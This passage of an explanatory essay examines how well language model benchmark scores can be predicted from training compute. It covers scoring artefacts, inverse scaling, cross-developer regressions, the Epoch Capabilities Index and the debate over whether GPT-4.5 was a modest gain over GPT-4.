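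### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual way of marking multiple-choice questions discards much of the regularity in the loss, even though choosing an option looks much simpler than writing a ten-token answer.

A base model gives a probability to every possible continuation of the text, not just to the options listed. To mark a question, the tester divides each option's probability by the total for all the options, so that the resulting shares add up to 1. The option with the largest share counts as the model's answer. The result therefore depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. The table gives an invented example.

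| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Probability of wrong option 1 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| Probability of wrong option 2 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Probability of wrong option 3 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Correct option's share of the total | 50% | 36% |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct option twice the probability that the smaller model does, so its loss on that option is lower. But the probability of one wrong option has risen sixfold, perhaps because similar phrases often appear in texts on the subject, so the larger model gets the question wrong.

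Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested five families of models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks and calculated how closely the result on each question followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the probability models gave to the correct option had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the measure also took the wrong options into account, and fell further when answers were marked only as right or wrong. The Brier score helped little, even though it is continuous, because it also depends on the wrong options.

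A smoother scoring rule can remove an artificial jump, as argued earlier, but the score may still be hard to predict. The OPT results fit this explanation. Across the 74 tasks, larger models gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong options, and accuracy improved when the gap between the two widened.

But Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues focused mostly on single questions. Averaging over hundreds of questions cancels out some of the unpredictable movement, so a benchmark score can follow a trend even when results on its individual questions do not.

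### How often do task scores follow a predictable trend?

Whether a lower loss means better performance depends heavily on which tasks and models researchers include. Lourie and colleagues reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study by Gadre and colleagues. They found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) followed a straight line when plotted against a simple mathematical transformation of the loss.

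Performance also improved on some of the other 61% of tasks as loss fell, but either too noisily to fit a line or along an S-shaped curve with a flat start. Others got worse or showed no trend. The 39% is the share of tasks on which a forecaster could have predicted performance with this simple method.

The experimental set-up also explains at least some of the irregularity in these results. Lourie and colleagues compared them with results from a second set of models, which had at most 1 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores went up and down in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second, which used more answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

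Apple researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. Earlier methods usually predicted loss or a similar quantity from compute, then predicted the task score from that. Each step adds its own error. Krajewski and colleagues instead fitted task accuracy directly to compute:

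−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, which is rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and Q rises towards 1.

The formula gives an S-shaped curve, much like the ten-token example. Suppose that for some test, ten times the compute halves −log Q, which is the same as taking the square root of the accuracy. If one model scored 1%, the next five, each with ten times the compute of the one before, would score 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. The gains are small at first, large in the middle and small again near the top, although the formula is a simple power law.

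To test the formula, Krajewski and colleagues fitted its constants on training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve popular benchmarks was about 2 percentage points. It was half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, but 5.6 points on GSM8K, the English set of mathematical word problems that Du and colleagues also used.

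These predictions are good, but two features of the test made them easier. The increase was only 6.7-fold, whereas for some years each whole-number GPT release from OpenAI was about a 100-fold increase over the last. When fitting the curves, the team also left out runs that scored within 5 percentage points of guessing, because those scores were too noisy. That is sensible for fitting a curve, but it means the method can't predict when models will begin to improve on a task where all of them are still guessing, which is the difficulty with emergent abilities.

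OpenAI made a longer extrapolation for GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, the company fitted a power law to smaller models' results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and extended it across a thousandfold gap in compute. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. Taking the logarithm turns a steep rise into a gradual one, as it does for ten-token answers. Performance on individual problems could still get worse with scale, even while the average improved smoothly.

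The optimistic and pessimistic results are therefore compatible. A developer with a fixed training recipe can often predict the average score on a familiar benchmark if its smaller models already do better than chance. Predictions of performance on a newly chosen task or a single question are much less reliable.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

On some tasks, performance falls as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* reported the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks. In one winning task, the model must end a famous phrase with an unusual word. Larger models had memorized the phrases better, so they were more likely to give the usual ending, which was wrong.

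On several of the prize tasks, performance later recovered in still larger models, giving a U-shaped curve. A plausible explanation is that these tasks contain an easy but wrong pattern and a harder correct one. Small models learn neither and guess. Medium-sized models learn the easy pattern and do worse than guessing, and only the largest learn the correct one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave the example of hindsight neglect, a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was a good decision, regardless of its outcome. OpenAI's earlier models had become worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. GPT-4 also differed from them in its post-training, so scale may not explain all of the improvement.

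A small drop between scores near the level of guessing may be due to chance. On RTE, a two-option test of whether one sentence follows from another, the three smallest GPT-3 models scored 52.3%, 48.4% and 46.9%, while the largest scored 72.9%. Someone who had seen only the first three results might have suspected inverse scaling.

A higher loss can be appropriate when the text makes little sense. Xia and colleagues used a 125-million-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model to generate text to which the small model assigned a high probability and the large one did not. Larger models had a higher loss on this text. But much of it was grammatical yet nonsensical, such as a sentence that begins with "Fortunately" and ends with a complaint, so a good model should assign it a low probability.

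Changes to the prompt or to later training can also help large models while harming small ones. The LAMBADA benchmark tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. When Brown and colleagues presented it as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with several examples, accuracy fell by almost 20% for the smallest GPT-3 model and rose by 10% for the largest. Wei and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion parameters.

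## Do models trained with more compute score higher across developers?

When researchers pool dozens or hundreds of models from different developers, the ones trained with more compute tend to score higher. But two models trained with the same compute can score very differently, and the models trained with the most compute also tend to be newer and to come from richer developers. The pooled evidence is therefore better for establishing that scores rise with compute than for estimating how much a tenfold increase in compute raises them.

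### Plotting scores against compute

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), from Epoch AI, plots models' scores on two difficult tests against their estimated training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than guessing, and some did worse because they couldn't follow the question format. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, though scores varied much more around the trend. On both tests, newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older models trained with the same compute.

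Benchmark scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve to them instead of a straight line. David Owen did this in a 2024 study of benchmark scores and training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Owen found performance moderately predictable from compute, and hardest to forecast before models reach the steep part of the curve.

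A later study of this kind covers 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions, and fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the score, rescaled so that guessing gives zero, and C is training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. The period effect captures improvements that all developers shared over time, and the developer effect captures any lasting advantage of one company over others. The remainder is specific to each model.

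They estimated β at 0.79, which means that a tenfold increase in compute would raise a score from 10% to about 20%, from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. The estimate has a standard error of 0.19, so a model that starts at 50% could plausibly rise to between about 60% and 76%.

Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores among all 809 models, and 45% among the 122 models from major developers. In the full set, compute, developer and release period together did not explain nearly half of the variation. Among models from major developers, after adjusting for these three factors, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute as a model at the 90th percentile to reach the same score.

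The slope also depended on which models were in the sample. Among the major developers' models, β was 1.10 for the half trained with less compute and 0.47 for the half trained with more. Compute may bring smaller gains at larger scales. The lower slope could also come from errors in the compute figures, which are rough guesses for many large models, because random errors in a predictor flatten the fitted slope.

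### The best scores at each level of compute

Many public models are modified versions of others, and some of the modifications make them worse. A developer planning a training run may care less about the average result than about what a good team could achieve with the same compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing test results and more than 2,000 new ones. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to pretraining compute, such that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of compute should score below it.

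At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve is at 83% for IFEval, a test of following instructions, 56% for MMLU-Pro and 54% for MATH Level 5. To test whether such curves hold for later models, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was mathematics, where newer models kept scoring above the old curve. Most of the periods were only three months long, but the curves also held up reasonably well, except in mathematics, for a separate set of models released up to March 2026.

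Base models trained with more compute quite often scored lower than ones trained with less, whereas the best post-trained scores rose fairly consistently with compute. Even for those best scores, compute was only moderately useful for prediction. When Zhang and colleagues predicted the next period's limit, the curve's error was about a fifth lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute.

The value of scale also varied by subject. Zhang and colleagues estimated how well the best models with 13 billion parameters could score at the start and end of the period their data covered. Their estimate rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. Larger models kept a clear lead on MMLU-Pro.

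### A few abilities behind many benchmarks

A model that scores well on one benchmark, such as exam questions, usually scores well on others, such as writing code. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used this correlation in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) to build a scaling law from existing models without training new ones.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" compares the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks. The models came from 21 families, such as Llama 2, which has versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The paper uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, then the combination that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component was roughly an average of all eight scores and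 captured nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly to coding. Together, the three captured about 97%.

The scaling law has two steps:

S = θ × log(C) + ν

log-odds of the score on a new task = β × S + α

S stands for a model's position on the components. In the first step, θ and ν differ between model families, because some developers get more capability from the same compute than others. In the second, β and α depend on the task but are the same for every family. So a Llama 2 model and an OPT model with the same S should do equally well on a new task, even if one took far more compute to train.

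In the first step, straight lines fitted to the first component within families had R² values above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. But many families contain only three to five models, and a line through three points often fits well. The slopes also differed a lot between families. A tenfold increase in compute raised the first component by 0.52 in Llama 2 but by only 0.13 in OPT.

The tests on new models are more convincing. Ruan and colleagues fitted their law to 47 weaker models, trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, and for the two arithmetic tasks they made the test harder by fitting only models with a quarter of that compute or less. The table compares their typical errors with those of a curve based directly on training compute. (The errors are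 the square roots of the published mean squared errors, in percentage points.)

| Task | Predicted from training compute | Predicted from other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions remained accurate. In another test, they left GPT-4 out of the data and predicted its performance as an agent from the scores of weaker models, again with small errors.

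These results are good evidence that benchmark scores share a common structure, but weaker evidence about compute. The successful predictions for new tasks were based on scores from other tests, and GPT-4 had no public compute figure to use. When Ruan and colleagues predicted directly from compute across model families, the errors were two to three times as large.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the first component is largely a proxy for model size and shouldn't be treated as an ability in its own right. Kearns built an alternative in which size affects several abilities, which in turn affect scores, and it predicted results on unfamiliar tests more accurately. Zhang and colleagues' finding that only the first of their three components rose clearly with compute is compatible with this. If Kearns is right, scale strongly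 affects test scores, but part of what looks like a general ability is a measure of scale.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Principal component analysis works best when nearly every model has taken nearly every test. Over longer periods this is rarely possible, because researchers keep replacing tests that have become too easy. The ECI gets around the problem by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models at the same time. Ho and colleagues set out the method with this formula:

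score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

In this formula, C is the model's capability, not its compute. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Examiners use the same idea, called item response theory, to compare students who took different tests.

Suppose three invented models have taken two tests, but only model B has taken both.

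| | Easier test | Harder test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 27% | not tested | 110 |
| Model B | 82% | 18% | 135 |
| Model C | not tested | 62% | 155 |

For simplicity, we assume both tests have a slope (α) of 0.10. Rearranging the formula gives C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α, so we can calculate from each score how far a model is above or below a test's difficulty.

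1. The scale has no natural zero, so begin by setting model B at 135.
2. Model B's 82% on the easier test puts it 15 points above that test's difficulty, which must therefore be 120.
3. Its 18% on the harder test puts it 15 points below that test's difficulty, which must be 150.
4. Model A's 27% on the easier test puts it 10 points below 120, at 110.
5. Model C's 62% on the harder test puts it 5 points above 150, at 155.

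Models A and C have no test in common, but model B's results put them on the same scale, 45 points apart. The formula also predicts that model C would score about 97% on the easier test and model A about 2% on the harder one.

In practice nobody knows the slopes beforehand, and scores are noisy, so a computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, so the estimates depend heavily on models that link different tests, as model B does. GPT-5 mini at its medium setting, for example, scored 78% on a practice version of a mathematics contest and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath, and Epoch AI put its ECI at about 142.

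Benchmarks with the same difficulty can have different slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model's capability must rise by about 35 points to take its expected score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same increase in score takes only about 13 points. A steep benchmark separates similar models well but is useful over only a narrow range of capability.

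The published index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* page. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These anchors are arbitrary, so only differences between models' ECI scores are meaningful. A model must have at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the fit in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work* page. This version gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a single estimate.

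A single capability score doesn't show how a model's strengths vary between tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher on a software engineering test than their overall capability implied, and lower on a test that involved images.

### Capability rises with the logarithm of compute

The ECI calculation uses only benchmark scores, not training compute or release dates, so any relation between capability and compute comes from the scores and not from an assumption in the method.

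When Ho and colleagues plotted estimated capability against the logarithm of training compute, the points lay roughly along a straight line. In the paper's original units, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Across all the models with a compute estimate, a tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of about 0.51. Within three generations of Meta's Llama models, each made with a single recipe, the average gain was only 0.39, and it ranged from 0.28 for Llama 3.1 to 0.46 for Llama 2. (These figures convert the published slopes, which use natural logarithms, to tenfold steps.)

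The pooled slope implies that going from GPT-4's capability to GPT-5's would take about 120 times the compute, while the average Llama slope implies about 500 times. The pooled slope probably overstates the effect of compute alone, because newer models usually have better methods as well as more compute. The Llama slopes avoid that problem, but each comes from just four models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why the Llama 3.1 slope was so low.

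Individual models can also be far from the trend line. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and used about a fifth as much training compute, yet its estimated capability was slightly higher.

### Why the pooled results are hard to interpret

These comparisons often omit the models that matter most for forecasts or rely on rough estimates to include them. Denain left out OpenAI's o1 and other top models because they had no compute estimate. Mertens and colleagues took the size and training data of 16 models, mostly large closed ones, from estimates on the website LifeArchitect.ai. Their general findings held without these 16 models, but leaving them out also removed much of the evidence about the largest training runs. They also excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use when answering.

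Several hundred models also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. In the data Mertens and colleagues used, 770 models from a public leaderboard came from only 211 base models. Variants of one base model share its data, its design and most of its compute, so they are closer to repeated measurements than to separate experiments. Mertens and colleagues allowed for this partly by treating each developer's models as a cluster when calculating the standard error.

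Compute also tends to rise with release date, and over the same years developers have learned what the tests look like, which can raise scores too. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 56 base models and found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones with the same compute by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. After they fine-tuned every model on the same practice questions, which were similar to the test questions but came from other sources, the gap shrank to about half a point on both tests.

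Newer models had apparently had more practice at this kind of task during training. Some developers, for example, included worked instructions in the pretraining data or chose their data according to its effect on benchmark scores. Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation, because the newer models' lead on two other multiple-choice tests depended on the format. They had a significant lead when the questions appeared with a list of lettered options, but not when the tester compared the probabilities of the possible answers to the same questions.

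Denain attributed newer models' higher scores at equal compute to algorithmic progress, but on MMLU and GSM8K much of that progress seems to have been preparation for the test. After the extra fine-tuning corrected for this, scores tracked compute more closely. A fitted curve based almost entirely on compute explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94%, and 96% of the variation in GSM8K scores, up from 90%.

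## What changed from GPT-2 to GPT-5?

From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI increased training compute roughly 20,000-fold, and each major release was clearly better than the last. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 but disappointed many people. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many tasks. Other things also changed with each release, and most of the compute figures are outsiders' estimates.

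### Compute and scores, release by release

| Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis for the figure | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | about 10²¹ | Rounded outside estimate | (starting point) |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.14 × 10²³ | OpenAI's own calculation | New data mixture, slightly different attention |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Leaked details of the training run | Image input, extensive post-training |
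| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | about 1 to 4 × 10²⁶ | Estimated number of chips and length of the run | New architecture and optimization methods, post-training on data from smaller models |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | probably less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's reasoning about OpenAI's situation | Much more reinforcement learning, reasoning before answering |

The GPT-2 figure follows from a comparison by Transformer, which equates 10²⁷ FLOP with a million GPT-2 training runs.

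The 2025 essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates GPT-4's training compute in three ways. The first multiplies a reported 280 billion active parameters by 13 trillion tokens and by 6, which gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second uses a reported 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 days at 33% of their top speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which gives 2.0 × 10²⁵. The third multiplies GPT-3's compute by 100, which gives about 3 × 10²⁵ but assumes the size of the increase. The first two results are close, but both rely on unofficial reports that may share a source, so their agreement is limited evidence that they are right. Epoch AI also counts GPT-4 among the models known to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. By the first two estimates, GPT-4 took about 64 to 70 times GPT-3's compute, somewhat less than the often-quoted 100-fold increase.

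GPT-4.5's training compute is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each H100 does about three times the work of an A100, and OpenAI again ran the chips at a third of their top speed, the total is between 1.0 × 10²⁶ and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5 to 22 times GPT-4's compute. The usual figure of ten times is near the middle of that range. In the GPT-4.5 system card, a document on the model's training and safety tests, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the model improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x", but this doesn't confirm the figure because improving efficiency tenfold is not the same as using ten times the compute.

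Few tests cover more than two of these models. The table gives scores in per cent unless it states otherwise.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 4 | 15 to 30 | | | |
| CoQA (questions in conversation, F1 score) | 55 | 82 to 85 | | | |
| Simulated bar exam | | | top 10% of candidates | | |
| MMMU (questions with images) | | | | 74.4 | 84.2 |
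| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | | | | 38.0 | 74.9 |
| METR time horizon, first estimate | 2.4 seconds | 8.9 seconds | 5.4 minutes | about 30 minutes | 138 minutes |
| METR time horizon, 2026 estimate | | | 3.5 minutes | | 214 minutes |

The lower GPT-3 scores are for an instruction alone and the higher ones for a prompt with worked examples.

Time horizon is the only measure that covers all five releases. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, collects software and research tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The web page *AI Doubling Rate* reproduces METR's figures for the oldest models, with a model called davinci-002 in place of GPT-3.

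By this measure, the largest increase in compute, about 300-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, came with the smallest gain, less than fourfold. Epoch AI calculated a 36-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and a 25-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. However, METR (2026) re-estimated many horizons in January with more tasks and new testing software, and GPT-4's fell while GPT-5's rose. With the new values, GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 is about 61-fold and GPT-4's gain over GPT-3 is about 24-fold, though the second figure mixes old and new estimates because METR did not retest GPT-3. The horizons support the claim that both steps were large, but they can't show which was larger.

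### Why GPT-3 and GPT-4 persuaded so many people

GPT-2's paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, already suggested that size alone might bring new abilities. In it, Radford plotted performance on many language tasks against model size, for models not trained specifically on those tasks. But GPT-2 was mostly a curiosity, and in early 2020 some researchers thought scaling was reaching its limits. Brown and colleagues cite one group who noted that doubling model size had added just 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. That group argued that adding further orders of magnitude of hardware and data was not the way forward.

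GPT-3, with ten times the parameters of any earlier model of its type, then raised the LAMBADA record from 68.0% to 86.4%. Scale explains only part of the gain, because GPT-3 scored 76.2% with an instruction alone and reached 86.4% with a fill-in-the-blank prompt that included examples. With that prompt, even the GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters beat the previous record-holder, which had 17 billion.

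The better evidence for scale comes from the GPT-3 series, whose models were built and trained in nearly the same way. The version with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly smaller than GPT-2, got less than half the largest model's score on TriviaQA. No later release came with a comparable public series.

GPT-4 persuaded a wider audience, mainly because people could see what it did. According to OpenAI, GPT-3.5 scored in around the bottom 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, and GPT-4 in around the top 10%. In the launch demonstration, GPT-4 turned a hand-drawn sketch of a website into a working one. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* describes GPT-3.5 as useful for little more than a proof of concept, whereas companies such as Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley put GPT-4 into their products. OpenAI presented GPT-4 as a milestone in "scaling up deep learning", and had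 predicted its loss from much smaller training runs.

It was reasonable to conclude that scale had contributed a lot to GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3, but the comparison mixes the effect of 64 to 70 times the compute with almost three years of other improvements. The original GPT-3 was a base model, while OpenAI spent six months aligning GPT-4, using lessons from ChatGPT. The gap also looked abrupt because the public had seen few models in between.

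### Why models became smaller after GPT-4

For two years after GPT-4, OpenAI released only smaller models. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters in total, GPT-4o about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Neither company had published these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price, since smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which also ran at least twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil thought the GPT-4o estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, but even at double the estimated size, GPT-4o would be several times smaller than GPT-4.

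Erdil attributes the shift to smaller models mainly to demand. After ChatGPT, companies had to answer far more requests than they had planned for, so it became worth training a small model on extra text to save on running costs. Reasoning strengthened this incentive, because the cost of each token matters more when a model writes, say, ten hidden tokens for every one the user sees. Many developers also moved from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's, a change that could shrink models only once. Developers could also spend compute on writing better training text instead of on a larger model. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably used distillation as well, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

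A smaller model can take just as much compute to train. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it may have taken more than GPT-4 did. But training compute for the best models grew more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Open models also became more capable at smaller sizes. By late 2024, Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did better than the original GPT-4 on a combined set of benchmarks.

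By early 2025, users were accustomed to much better models at lower prices, with little visible growth in scale. GPT-4.5 had to compete with those models.

### Was GPT-4.5 a modest gain?

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) described the model as a step forward in scaling up pretraining and reported its scores alongside those of GPT-4o and o3-mini. OpenAI had trained o3-mini, a small reasoning model, to work through problems at length before answering.

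| Test (scores in per cent) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
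| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |

Critics considered GPT-4.5 very expensive, only somewhat better than GPT-4o and often worse than o3-mini. The web page *GPT 4.5* reports that the model cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token, and calls it "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's only 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the type of question. OpenAI itself wrote in the system card that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model". Six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from developers.

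Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, took the opposite view. He said in The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* that GPT-4.5 matched the company's projections and that its benchmark gains were similar to those from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI didn't publish the projections, so outsiders have had to test the claim in other ways.

#### The choice of baseline

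Defenders of GPT-4.5 argue that its gains should be measured against the original GPT-4 of March 2023, because that was the baseline for the tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4o already included some of the progress made after the original GPT-4.

METR's first estimates of the time horizon were 5.4 minutes for the original GPT-4 and 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o, compared with about 30 minutes for GPT-4.5. That is a gain of between five- and sixfold over GPT-4, but only about threefold over GPT-4o. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the horizon grew 36-fold. At that rate of growth with compute, ten times the compute would have multiplied the horizon by about seven, which is fairly close to GPT-4.5's gain over the original GPT-4. At the rate from GPT-2 to GPT-3, however, the expected gain would have been only 1.7-fold, so the comparison depends heavily on which earlier step we choose. METR's figure for GPT-4.5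 is also rough, because it comes from quick experiments on an unfinished version of the model, with agent software designed for OpenAI's o1.

The original GPT-4 is the right baseline for judging whether progress per release had slowed, because the steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 both included better methods as well as more compute. But comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of the extra pretraining. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.5 used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback similar to GPT-4o's, so some of its lead over GPT-4 must come from two years of better post-training.

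Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o removes some of that problem but adds another, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute GPT-4o took. At the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4.5 could have used 2 to 44 times as much. If the true ratio is near the low end, the modest gain over GPT-4o is not surprising. Erdil also suspects that GPT-4o learned from a larger model, in which case its own compute total would leave out some of the compute that contributed to its performance.

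#### The expected trend

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* found that GPT-4.5 performed on or above the trend set by Meta's Llama 3 models. The essay fitted this trend to the benchmark scores of eight text-only models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, then extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute. Meta released the eight models over eight months in 2024, so its methods probably changed little and the differences between the models should mostly reflect compute.

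This is better evidence than impressions of the launch, but it compares Meta's methods with OpenAI's. GPT-4.5 could be on the Llama trend because its extra compute worked as expected, or because better data and post-training made up for a disappointing return on compute. A second estimate in the essay started from GPT-4's scores and added the expected improvement. It gave a similar answer, but only by assuming that methods became four times as efficient each year. Over two years that is a 16-fold gain, larger than the tenfold gain from compute.

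GPT-4.5 scored 17.8 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA. On Epoch AI's trend of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of that size would take about 30 times the compute. This gain was therefore larger than expected, even measured against GPT-4o, the less favourable baseline. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4.5 gained only 7.3 points, and coding was where OpenAI faced the strongest competition.

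A model can also match the trend and still disappoint. If each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points, each additional point takes more compute than the last. A customer could reasonably decline to pay ten or more times GPT-4o's price, even if the model did exactly as well as the trend predicted.

#### The missing reasoning training

GPT-4.5 answered without the long reasoning of o1 or o3-mini, and defenders say this made it look weaker than it was. The scores largely fit that explanation. o3-mini did far better on contest mathematics and fixing software bugs, where working step by step helps a great deal, while GPT-4.5 did far better on SimpleQA, which mostly tests factual knowledge. We should expect this pattern if extra pretraining mainly adds knowledge and reasoning training mainly helps a model use it.

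But the lack of reasoning training explains only GPT-4.5's losses to reasoning models. It can't explain why GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o was small on some tests, because GPT-4o had no such training either. According to Transformer, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI also considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Reasoning training wouldn't explain that gap either, since Claude 3.6 Sonnet came from the generation before such training became common.

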